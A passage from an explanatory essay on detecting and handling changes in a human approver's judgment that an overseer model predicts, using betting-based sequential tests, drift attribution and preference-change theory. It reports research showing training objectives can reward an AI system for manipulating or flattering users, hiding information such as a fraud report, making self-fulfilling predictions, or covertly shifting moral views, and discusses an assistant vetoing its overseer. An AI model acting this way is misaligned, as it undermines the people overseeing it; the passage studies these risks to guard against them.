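The same product can be read as a gambler's money. The developers start with $1 and bet on a change. Each disagreement triples their stake and each agreement reduces it to 89.5% of what it was. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895, which equals 1, so the game is fair. A result known as Ville's inequality limits how often a fair game can mislead them:

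P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 1%, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most one in 100. If the chance were higher, gamblers who stopped on reaching $100 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The developers can therefore check the balance after every answer, for as long as they like, and raise an alarm if it reaches $100.

An e-process is a running total of this kind. It is never negative, and if nothing has changed, its average value is at most 1 whenever the observer decides to stop. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes e-processes as a generalization of likelihood ratios to cases where "nothing has changed" covers many possibilities. In Mara's case, these can include every disagreement rate up to 5%. If the chance of disagreement on the next answer is q, the average multiplier is 0.895 + 2.105q, which is at most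 1 whenever q is at most 0.05.

Suppose five of Mara's first 12 answers disagree with the model. The stake is then 3⁵ × 0.895⁷, or about $112, so the developers raise an alarm after 12 answers. Twelve agreements would have left them with 26 cents. A typical change takes longer to show. Once agreement has fallen to 85%, the natural logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 ≈ 0.070

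per answer. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats. Reaching $100 takes ln 100, or 4.605 nats, so the alarm comes after about 66 answers on average. The true figure is slightly higher, because the last disagreement usually carries the stake past $100.

That is close to the 67 answers of the fixed test, but the chance of a false alarm is now 1% over any length of time, instead of 5% at a single look. With an alarm at $20, which allows a 5% chance, the average falls to about 43 answers. An unlucky run can take much longer than these averages.

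The bet also depends on a guess about the size of the change. Mara's rule about quotes lowered agreement to about 90%, and at that rate a bet designed for 85% takes about 470 answers to reach $100. A bet designed for 90%, which doubles after a disagreement and falls to 94.7% of its value after an agreement, takes about 223. Since the developers don't know the size of the change in advance, they can put 50 cents on each bet and add the results. The total is still a fair game. The better bet now has to grow 200-fold instead of 100-fold, so the average delay is at most about 257 answers for a fall to 90% and 75 for a fall to 85%. Shin and colleagues combine more than two bets in this way to cover a range of possible changes.

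### When the date of the change is unknown

A bet placed long before the change is nearly worthless by the time the change comes. While agreement stays at 95%, the logarithm of the stake falls by about 0.051 per answer, so after a year, or 3,650 answers, the original dollar has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10⁸⁰. If agreement then falls to 85%, the stake needs another 2,700 answers to reach $100, which would take Mara nine months.

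CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by starting again whenever the stake drops below $1. If L_n is the multiplier for answer n, the running total is

M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

Suppose Mara agrees with the model ten times and then disagrees three times. A single stake falls to 33 cents during the agreements and recovers to about $8.90 after the disagreements, while the CUSUM total rises to $27. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains the method in logarithms. The sum of the log-ratios drifts downward before a change and upward after it, and CUSUM measures how far the sum has risen above its lowest point.

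Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the developers keep adding money, and sooner or later there will be a false alarm. They can still control how often. The argument is easiest to follow for a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds a new dollar before every answer:

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

After n answers the developers have put in n dollars. The game is fair, so if nothing has changed, they hold n dollars on average. If they raise an alarm when their total reaches $10,000, they must on average have put in at least $10,000 by then, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 answers. Shin and colleagues call any running total with this property an e-detector, and their proof doesn't require the answers to be independent. The CUSUM total is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so the guarantee also covers CUSUM.

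Mara gives ten answers a day, so 10,000 answers take her almost three years. After a fall to 85%, either total reaches $10,000 in about ln 10,000 / 0.070, or 131 answers, which takes 13 days. With 5% of requests checked, the assistant makes about 262 extra wrong decisions in that time. This is about twice as many as in the week it takes to collect 67 answers, but it comes with one false alarm in three years instead of two or three a year.

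*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change comes close to the shortest possible as the permitted rate of false alarms falls toward zero. He proved this by treating a procedure like CUSUM as a collection of one-sided tests. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out that these results apply to the exact likelihood ratio, so they don't cover a bet designed for 85% agreement when agreement has fallen to 90%.

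A limit of $10,000 is higher than CUSUM needs to keep false alarms to one per 10,000 answers. By a standard approximation, a limit of about $320 would give the same rate and reduce the delay from 131 answers to about 75. But that calculation assumes that Mara's answers are independent and that her old rate of agreement was exactly 95%. Shin and colleagues warn that without such knowledge, it is hard to find a lower limit that is safe.

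The developers could also keep a strict cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They would place a new bet before every answer, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, but shrink each successive bet so that the total never exceeds $1. For example, the nth bet could be 1/(n(n + 1)) dollars. The later the change, the smaller the bet placed just before it, so the delay in detecting the change grows with the logarithm of the number of answers before it. The table compares the three approaches when agreement falls to 85% after a year.

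| Bets | False alarms if nothing changes | Average answers from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar on the first day, alarm at $100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | About 2,700 |
| A smaller bet before each answer, adding up to $1, alarm at $100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | About 300 |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at $10,000 | At least 10,000 answers on average before the first | About 131 |

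For an assistant that will run for years, an occasional false alarm is probably better than a late one. The developers have to investigate a false alarm, but a late alarm lets outdated approvals continue.

Betting also makes it easier to watch for narrow changes. Suppose the developers sort requests into non-overlapping categories and keep a separate Shiryaev–Roberts total for each. Each answer adds one dollar to one category, so the combined total still averages n dollars after n answers. Raising an alarm when any category reaches $10,000 therefore keeps the overall guarantee, however many categories there are. If the bet in each category is that agreement has fallen from 95% to 50%, a disagreement multiplies that category's total by 10, and four disagreements in a row raise an alarm. Random checks reach a spoken quote about every two days, so if the developers had made spoken quotes a category,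 Mara's new rule would trigger an alarm after about eight days. In *Who Drifted*, a single e-process covering all topics never detected a mild decline on one topic, even with 30% of items sampled, but separate e-processes for each topic detected it.

### Answers that depend on one another

The fair-game argument requires the chance of disagreement on the next answer to be at most 5%, given all the answers before it. The chance can vary from answer to answer within that limit. Shin and colleagues give the example of a basketball team whose chance of winning changes from game to game with form and injuries.

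Mara's moods could break this condition. Suppose she disagrees with the model about 5% of the time overall, but about 30% of the time on a bad afternoon. If ten random checks fall on such an afternoon, there is a 15% chance of at least five disagreements, which would raise a new $1 stake above $100. If her answers were independent and her disagreement rate stayed at 5%, the chance would be less than one in 15,000. Related cases cause the same problem. If she decides against one conference and therefore refuses five hotel bookings, that single decision multiplies the stake by 243.

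To prevent this, the developers can bet once per group. They average the multipliers for all the answers in a group, such as one afternoon or one conference, and multiply the stake by that average. The average multiplier is fair no matter how the answers within the group are related, as long as a bad group can't be predicted from earlier ones. An afternoon with five disagreements in ten then multiplies the stake by 1.9 instead of 139. But the stake also grows more slowly when accuracy really has dropped. After a fall to 85%, the average time for a fresh stake to reach $100 rises from about seven days to 27.

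Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which calculates the probability of each answer from the answers before it. Under certain conditions, its delay is nearly the shortest possible. But to use it, the developers would need a good model of how long Mara's moods last.

A changing mix of cases is a separate problem. The bet designed for 85% starts to gain money when disagreement passes about 9%, so conference season, which raises it to 11%, could produce an alarm by itself. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, avoids this by calculating each ratio for the particular case. If the model used to disagree with Mara on 17% of travel requests and 2% of equipment requests, and the developers bet on a ten-point rise in both, the multipliers are:

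| Category | Disagreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.27 / 0.17 ≈ 1.6 | 0.73 / 0.83 ≈ 0.88 |
| Equipment | 0.12 / 0.02 = 6 | 0.88 / 0.98 ≈ 0.90 |

A disagreement about travel is now weak evidence, and getting many travel requests doesn't make the bet profitable. Choi's guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even when the tester picks the next case based on earlier answers, so the developers can ask extra questions about a suspicious category mid-test.

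These tests still require knowing the old disagreement rates. If the true rate was 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the average multiplier is 1.02, and the game slightly favors an alarm even when nothing has changed. Tenzer and colleagues prove for their own test that such an error raises the chance of a false alarm by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions of the data so far. This distance can grow as answers accumulate, so a small error can matter in a long test. A simple precaution is to bet against a cautious figure, such as 7%, although real changes then take longer to detect.

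### When the form of the change is unknown

Conformal test martingales don't require the old rates in advance. They turn each observation into a score, such as how improbable Mara's answer was under the overseer model, and rank that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, each rank is equally likely. A bettor makes money if new scores keep falling near one end of the ranking.

In the usual version, each new observation joins the set used for comparison. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that after a change, the comparison set fills up with new observations, which soon stop looking unusual. They keep the set fixed instead. Ranks calculated against the same set are no longer independent, but Kuang and Xia work out exactly how they depend on each other. With n observations in the fixed set, the chance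 that the next one, at step t, has rank j is

(1 + number of earlier new observations with rank j) / (n + t)

Bets against these probabilities are fair, so Ville's inequality applies again. The method assumes that, without a change, observations are independent draws from a single distribution, so conference season could trigger an alarm. Kuang and Xia also prove that when the comparison set is fixed, its size limits how reliably any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can detect a change. The size of Mara's file of old answers therefore limits how reliably her new answers can reveal a change.

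*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bettor that can change what it bets on as data arrive. Before each observation, it picks a feature predicted to be more common after the change. The bet pays according to how strongly the new observation shows that feature, compared with the average in a set of old observations. A language model can suggest the features, such as "refused, with no written quote" in Mara's case. On three real datasets, these adaptive monitors detected changes sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate. Features suggested by a language model worked fastest when the change was narrow and easy to describe.

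Zhou and colleagues assume independent observations and require the bettor to choose a feature without using the old observations kept for comparison. Their guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large comparison set, although 30 observations were enough in their experiments. The monitor would also need Mara's answers along with the requests, because the requests alone would not reveal a change in how she judges them.

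If the developers have heard about Mara's new rule, they can bet on it directly. Choi's method compares the old model with a corrected version that someone wrote down before seeing the answers used in the test. Suppose the old model gives a spoken quote a 95% chance of approval and the corrected one gives it 10%. Each refusal of a spoken quote then multiplies the stake by 18, so two refusals turn $1 into $324. The two models make the same predictions for all other requests, so those answers leave the stake unchanged.

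Choi shows that such an alarm supports the corrected model over the old one but doesn't establish why the answers changed. If Mara had become stricter about everything, she would refuse spoken quotes too, and the bet on the new rule would win even though that rule wasn't why she refused.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Disagreement between the overseer model and Mara can increase even if Mara hasn't changed, for example because a supplier updated the language model that the overseer model runs on, or because staff started filing new kinds of requests.

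*Who Drifted* separates two such causes for companies that use an AI judge to score their product. One e-process raises an alarm when the judge's scores fall, which could mean the product got worse or the judge got stricter. To tell these apart, Li sets aside 200 items that people have already scored. After every five items in the stream, the current judge scores one of the 200 again, and a second e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. The 200 items stay the same, so a change in the judge can affect this gap but a change in the product can't.

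If the second e-process raises an alarm before the first, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the first has raised an alarm by the end of that window, the verdict is that the product changed. When both have changed, the verdict is still that the judge changed, because its scores of the product can't be trusted until someone recalibrates it.

Li tested the method on chatbot replies and on summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. When a newer, more lenient model replaced the judge, the method reached the correct verdict in all 60 runs on replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and it never attributed the change to the product. That was partly because the first e-process detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them.

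A judge told to score more strictly was a harder test. On replies, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300. On summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the errors fell from five to none. The longer wait delayed the result but didn't reduce the number of real product changes detected. The method made errors far more often when it had too few human-scored items. With 50 of them, and one rescored after every 20 items, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on replies in which only the judge had changed.

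The design works only if the human scores remain correct. An overseer model can't rely on that, because the human may have changed too. Suppose Mara's developers set aside 200 of her old answers and she then starts refusing spoken quotes. The overseer model still matches her old approvals, so the second e-process raises no alarm, and the method wrongly attributes the change to the requests. If the developers then retrain the model correctly on her new answers, it stops matching the old ones, and the second e-process flags the correction as a fault. Li acknowledges that human labels can go stale and recommends having people relabel the items periodically.

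For Mara, the test has to include answering old requests again. The developers need to compare the model's current predictions on old requests with its original ones, Mara's current answers to the same requests with her original ones, and the model's predictions with Mara's answers on new requests.

| Model on old requests | Mara on old requests | Agreement on new requests | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
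| Different predictions | Same answers | Falls | Somebody changed the model or the software around it |
| Same predictions | Different answers | Falls | Mara changed, or learned something new about the old cases |
| Same predictions | Same answers | Falls | The mix of requests changed, or the file has no requests of the kind affected |
| Different predictions | Different answers | Rises or falls | Both changed, and the developers should restore the old model before measuring Mara |

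"Same answers" means Mara contradicts her earlier answers no more often than noise would explain. The first comparison takes none of her time, since the developers only have to rerun the model.

The second comparison is slow, for the same reason that Li's method sometimes identified the wrong source of a change. If Mara reverses her usual answer on a tenth of all requests, a well-chosen bet on new requests reaches $100 after about 79 answers, but a bet on repeated questions takes about 147. If she answers equal numbers of both, the developers will get an alarm about the new requests long before they have evidence about her, and they might wrongly conclude that she hasn't changed.

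They can save time by using the first alarm to decide which old requests to repeat. If the recent disagreements mostly involve spoken quotes, they can ask her again about randomly chosen old requests of that kind. If she has reversed her usual answer on all requests of that kind, she will contradict her old answers about 90.5% of the time instead of 9.5%. Each contradiction then multiplies the stake by 9.5, and three in a row raise it above $800.

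Some companies already look for errors in their human raters as well as in the model. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta checks AI judges that score conversations between businesses' AI agents and customers. The judge and a human reviewer score each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a second reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning, and senior annotators audit a sample of these decisions. When accuracy drops too far, Meta investigates both the human raters and the judge, without assuming which is at fault. A disagreement can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge.

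After such investigations, the process caught 80% of failed conversations on one product, up from 58%. On another, it caught 81% of the cases in which the business hadn't supplied the necessary information, up from 24%. Luo and Gao note that these were recoveries from incidents, with no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

Mara should be the second reviewer of her own answers, on another day. Unlike a rater at Meta, whom senior annotators can overrule, she has the final say on what she would approve. She would first answer the request again without help, then see her earlier answer and the model's prediction. If she withdraws her earlier answer, it was probably a slip. If she says that it depends on something the request didn't mention, the description needs another field. If she stands by her earlier answer, the model is wrong about her now, even if it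 used to be right.

Near-perfect agreement can be a warning too. Late in Meta's audit, the reviewers' labels came to match the auditors' labels on every measure. Luo and Gao take this to mean that the reviewers' accuracy could no longer be measured, and they advise against reporting any accuracy figure for them after that point. If Mara starts agreeing with the assistant every time, she may be approving by reflex or reading its predictions before she decides. A bet that agreement has fallen would miss this, so the developers could run a second bet that it has risen from 95% to 99%. Each agreement multiplies the stake on the second bet by 1.042 and each disagreement cuts it to a fifth, so 224 agreements in a row would take it to $10,000.

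## Which changes of view the model should follow

After an alarm shows that Mara's answers have changed, the developers still have to decide whether to update the overseer model to match. She may have learned something about fraud, been tired for a month, or been persuaded by her own assistant.

### Latest, earlier, average or reflective

The model could follow Mara's latest view, her earlier one, an average of the two, or the view she would hold after careful reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on why the person's view changed.

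Following Mara's latest view is the simplest option to justify. She is the overseer today, and an assistant that acts on what she used to think is no longer under her control. Nobody has to judge whether her reasons for changing her mind are good. However, her latest answers may also reflect fatigue, misreading or persuasion, and the model will copy those effects too.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant should arguably follow the earlier instruction, because she gave it for exactly this situation. But people also find good reasons to drop their old rules, and an assistant that always preferred Mara's earlier view would still be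 paying on spoken quotes.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) argues that a person whose values change should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values their past, present and future selves place on it. He treats the person as a corporation of these selves, with the present self as chief executive. A self gets more weight if it shares more memories, beliefs and values with the present one, or if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices.

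In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she would always value at 6, or a police officer, which she now values at 2. Police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then value the job at 18. If w is the weight of her future self, joining the police is better when

2(1 − w) + 18w > 6,

which means w must be more than 1/4. Pettigrew also reduces a future self's weight as its values move away from the present ones, so a self with extreme values can't dominate the average.

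Averaging in Mara's old preferences could lead the assistant to approve a booking she now refuses, if she once wanted such bookings strongly enough. Pettigrew's method is also meant for the person making the choice. When Mara decides, she can give her past and future selves as much weight as she likes. A model that correctly predicts her decision already includes that weighting, so averaging in her old answers would count her past self twice.

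A reflective view, which Christiano's Arthur aims at, leaves out slips and the effects of tiredness. But nobody can observe it directly, so developers could explain away any disagreement with Mara by assuming she hadn't thought enough.

Some reflective views may also be impossible to predict. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change their core preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). If discovering a fraud is like this for Mara, she could not have predicted by reflection what she would think afterwards. Elizabeth Harman replies that people can learn about parenthood from friends who become parents. Developers could likewise study managers who have dealt with fraud. But Sarah Moss points out that such evidence about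 other people gives someone knowledge about themselves only if they know they aren't an exception.

There may be no single reflective view to find. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the idea that laws should make people better off by their own judgment. They find that this standard gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

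The latest view is therefore the best default. It is the only one of the four that Mara can correct simply by answering. Its main weakness is that the assistant may have helped produce it.

### Dynamic-reward decision processes

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of systems that can change the people they serve. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

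A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. Two versions of the same person can rate the same action differently, and the designer has to choose whose rating counts.

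In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. If only his rating at the end counts, converting him scores higher than doing nothing even in a single step, because he already rates the theories at +100 by then.

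Using Bob's initial ratings throughout avoids this only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he already believed them when the developers recorded his ratings, the policy with the highest reward is to keep him believing them. If he lost interest on his own, the system would get more reward by drawing him back in.

Common training methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximize total clicks add up people's reactions as they occur. Chatbot developers often train on people's ratings of finished replies, which is closer to judging at the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward flattery or hiding information. Other developers learn a reward function once and then train a system to maximize it, so the system keeps serving the person's initial view. An assistant that plans ahead to satisfy a frozen model of Mara would do the same. If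 she could overrule its payments, it would score better by keeping the fraud report from her. Retraining the model regularly might not help, because a person whose views the system has kept from changing will express the same views again.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
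| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old views, or push an aspiring poet into a life he then hates |
| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
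| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their views develop | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence away from that version |
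| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. More data about Bob wouldn't solve the problem, since the analysis already assumes complete knowledge of his reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, Bob might be a student who hates his first mathematics lessons and then comes to love the subject. An algorithm given only the numbers can't distinguish this story from the original.

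### How scoring accuracy can reward changing the overseer

Developers usually score an overseer model on whether it predicts Mara correctly. This doesn't reward the model for pleasing her, but it can reward making her more predictable.

Suppose Mara approves 60% of requests for a certain kind of conference, with no pattern that the model can detect. The model's best strategy is to predict yes every time, which is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the assistant writes a summary of each request for her and starts putting the benefits of the conference first. If she comes to approve 90% of these requests, the same prediction is right 90% of the time. If the summaries instead led her to refuse 90%, predicting no every time would be just as accurate. In both cases accuracy rises because her decisions have become easier to predict, but the figure would look the same if the model had learned more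 about her.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyze the general problem. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the forecast with the best score is generally not an honest one. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

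f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once announced, because f(p) equals p at those points. Under the quadratic rule, a common proper scoring rule, they earn expected scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. But the AI earns the highest possible expected score, 0.89, by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes the true probability of a run 94.6%.

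This incentive arises only if the predictor gains from its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some ordinary procedures, including repeatedly refitting a model to the latest outcomes, lead to predictions that are accurate or nearly accurate after people have reacted to them, without rewarding the model for choosing among outcomes. An overseer model that developers only refit to Mara's answers therefore has no incentive to steer her, although it could still settle into a self-fulfilling pattern if she saw its predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how steering could still arise, for instance if a model learned to search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

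Hiding the prediction until Mara has answered, as the random checks do, helps, but the prediction may still affect her later through the purchases it leads to. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers asking for a separate prediction for each action that people could take in response. For example, the model might predict what Mara would say next month both if the assistant paid an invoice and if it didn't. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of such forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Developers should also avoid using the overseer model's accuracy to reward the system that writes Mara's summaries, since that system can most directly change her answers.

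### Evidence from chatbots and their users

Experiments with chatbots suggest that such influence can be strong and hard to notice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, with effect sizes of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, which grew to between 1.0 and 2.1 after two weeks. The control conversations didn't shift people's judgments. Participants weren't aware of the attempt to persuade them, and they rated both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

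The sample was small and the chatbot was instructed to persuade, so ordinary summaries would probably have weaker effects. But the result makes it less reliable to judge a change of view by whether it lasts. A change that lasts for weeks is unlikely to be noise, but manipulation could still have caused it.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a three-stage design that Mara's developers could copy. Its 124 participants first judged moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot programmed to take a moral position, and two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again. Mara could answer a set of old requests before the assistant starts writing summaries, again while she is using them, and a third time after two weeks without them. If her answers changed in the second stage and stayed changed in the third, the summaries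 might have changed her standards, though other events during those weeks could also have done so.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study influence in both directions. In their mathematical model, an AI adviser learns from a group of people who also learn from it, while everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity. The people treat the adviser's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count their own beliefs twice. The adviser then learns from their increased confidence. Let λ₁ be how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the adviser, where 1 means as much as oneself. With N − 1 people and one adviser, the group becomes locked into a false belief if

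(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. With only Mara and her assistant, the product of the two levels must exceed 1. If the assistant trusts her as much as itself, she would have to trust its summaries more than her own judgment, which an overworked overseer might do. The model applies best to factual questions, such as whether a supplier is reliable. It fits her standards less well, because they have no true value separate from her.

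Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them consult an authority that summarized the group's opinions. On one topic, opinions began in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. In logs of real conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell abruptly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower. The drop fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks, and in some cases variety increased over time. The logs also describe large groups of users, so they can't show that any one person's views became fixed.

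### Marks of a legitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. This requires a way to tell the two apart. Four plausible signs of a legitimate change are that the person learned something new, thought about it, wasn't manipulated and endorses the change later. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) similarly proposes that people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. Mara's rule about quotes easily meets these criteria, but other changes are harder to judge.

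| Change | New information | Reflection | No manipulation | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara requires written quotes after a fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mara is tired and starts judging requests by price alone | No | Little | Yes | Likely |
| Slanted summaries make Mara more lenient | Yes, but selected | Yes | No | Likely |
| Mara's employer openly orders her to choose the cheapest option | Only about the employer's wishes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps not |

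Later endorsement is the least reliable of the four. Pettigrew criticizes the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" with the example of choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. A reader who gets absorbed in any book will be glad to have read whichever one she picks, so she can't use her later gladness to choose between them. But if she would rather read the romance now, that is a reason to pick it. Similarly, Mara might endorse leniency after one set of summaries and strictness after another. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that choosing an option can itself lead people to value it more, especially when their initial preferences were weak. Mara's opinion before the change therefore matters too, including whether she would have agreed to be influenced that way.

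If Mara seems tired, the developers can give her a few old requests on a quiet morning, with the full files and plenty of time. If she goes back to weighing urgency and quality as well as price, the model should keep those criteria. If she still looks only at the price, she may have learned that the other details rarely matter, and the model should be updated to match.

Summaries need a different test, because even a rested and attentive Mara would be judging what the assistant chose to show her. The July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It measures the shift by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. When developers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare what people do in a fixed situation.

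Mara's developers could make such a comparison by randomly choosing half of her random checks and giving her the original files for those, without a summary. If summaries raise her approval rate from 80% to 90%, the developers would need about 217 requests of each kind to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. At ten checks a day, that takes about 43 days. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good summary may include a fact she would have missed, so the developers would have to read the summaries and see what they left out. The comparison also can't detect influence that carries over to requests without summaries, so the three-stage test is useful as well.

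The employer's order fails some of the tests, yet the assistant should follow it. Mara approves spending on the employer's behalf, and an openly stated budget rule is a normal part of her job even if she dislikes it. Suppose instead that a director threatens to dismiss her unless she approves his brother's invoices. An overseer model trained on her answers would correctly predict that she approves them. Using her latest answers or a better test of her preferences can't fix the problem, because she is approving the invoices under threat. She needs a way to report the threat to somebody outside the director's control. If she reports that some approvals were forced, the assistant shouldn't treat them as examples of her judgment.

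### The risk of giving the system a veto

If the assistant may ignore changes of view it considers illegitimate, it can dismiss any refusal as fatigue or manipulation. Mara's authority would then depend on the assistant's opinion of her reasons. She couldn't easily correct a mistake, because the assistant could dismiss her complaint on the same grounds. The risk is greatest when the assistant's training gives it something to gain from her earlier view.

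The developers or a colleague chosen by Mara could instead review each suspected change. That would remove the assistant's veto but give one to the reviewer, who may have interests of their own. A reviewer is most useful for finding problems that Mara can't see, such as slanted summaries, and should report them to her rather than decide for her.

Another reply is that the assistant can report a suspicious change without having the power to ignore it. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people the inconsistencies in their own answers. The assistant could tell Mara that she approved most requests of a certain kind in March but refused most such requests this week, and ask which answers it should follow. Her reply would be final. Even this question could influence her, because the wording and order of questions affect the preferences people express, as Kanwal and Tran explain. An assistant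 that kept asking whether she was sure could wear her down. It should ask once about each change, in neutral words that someone else has checked.

Developers can also restrict the assistant's influence without judging Mara's views. They can hide predictions, test summaries against the original files, and keep accuracy out of the summary writer's rewards. None of these measures allows the assistant to reject an answer she has given.

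While the cause of a change is uncertain, the assistant can treat stricter and more lenient answers differently. If Mara seems to have become stricter, it can stop approving the affected requests immediately and send her any that are urgent. If she seems to have become more lenient, it can send her those requests until she confirms the new standard. In both cases she makes the decisions herself, so the assistant gains no veto. She would have to answer more questions, and some requests would be delayed, which could matter for an emergency repair. This rule would also not catch summaries that wrongly made her stricter, so the developers need to look for unexplained refusals as well as unexplained approvals.

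## Updating the model without losing what still holds

After the alarm, Mara's developers show her 40 requests based on a spoken quote, and she refuses all of them. She also confirms that the assistant should follow her new standard. The record still holds 300 older requests of this kind, all of which she approved. The developers hold back ten of the refusals for testing and add the other 30 to the record. If they retrain the overseer model and weight every answer equally, it learns from 300 approvals and 30 refusals and predicts a 91% chance of approval, so the assistant keeps paying.

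The update has to reverse that prediction without changing the model's judgments about other travel and equipment requests. It should also apply to cases nobody has asked Mara about, such as a price left on voicemail or a written quote that the supplier later raised by phone.

### Measuring the two errors

An update can erase judgments that Mara still holds, or leave in place judgments that she has dropped. Developers can measure the first error on a retention set, which contains cases where her judgment hasn't changed, and the second on a changed set, which contains her fresh answers on the kind of case where it has. Both sets are kept out of training.

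forgetting = (cases the model got right before the update and wrong after it) / (all cases in the retention set)

dead judgments kept = (cases where the model still predicts her old answer) / (all cases in the changed set)

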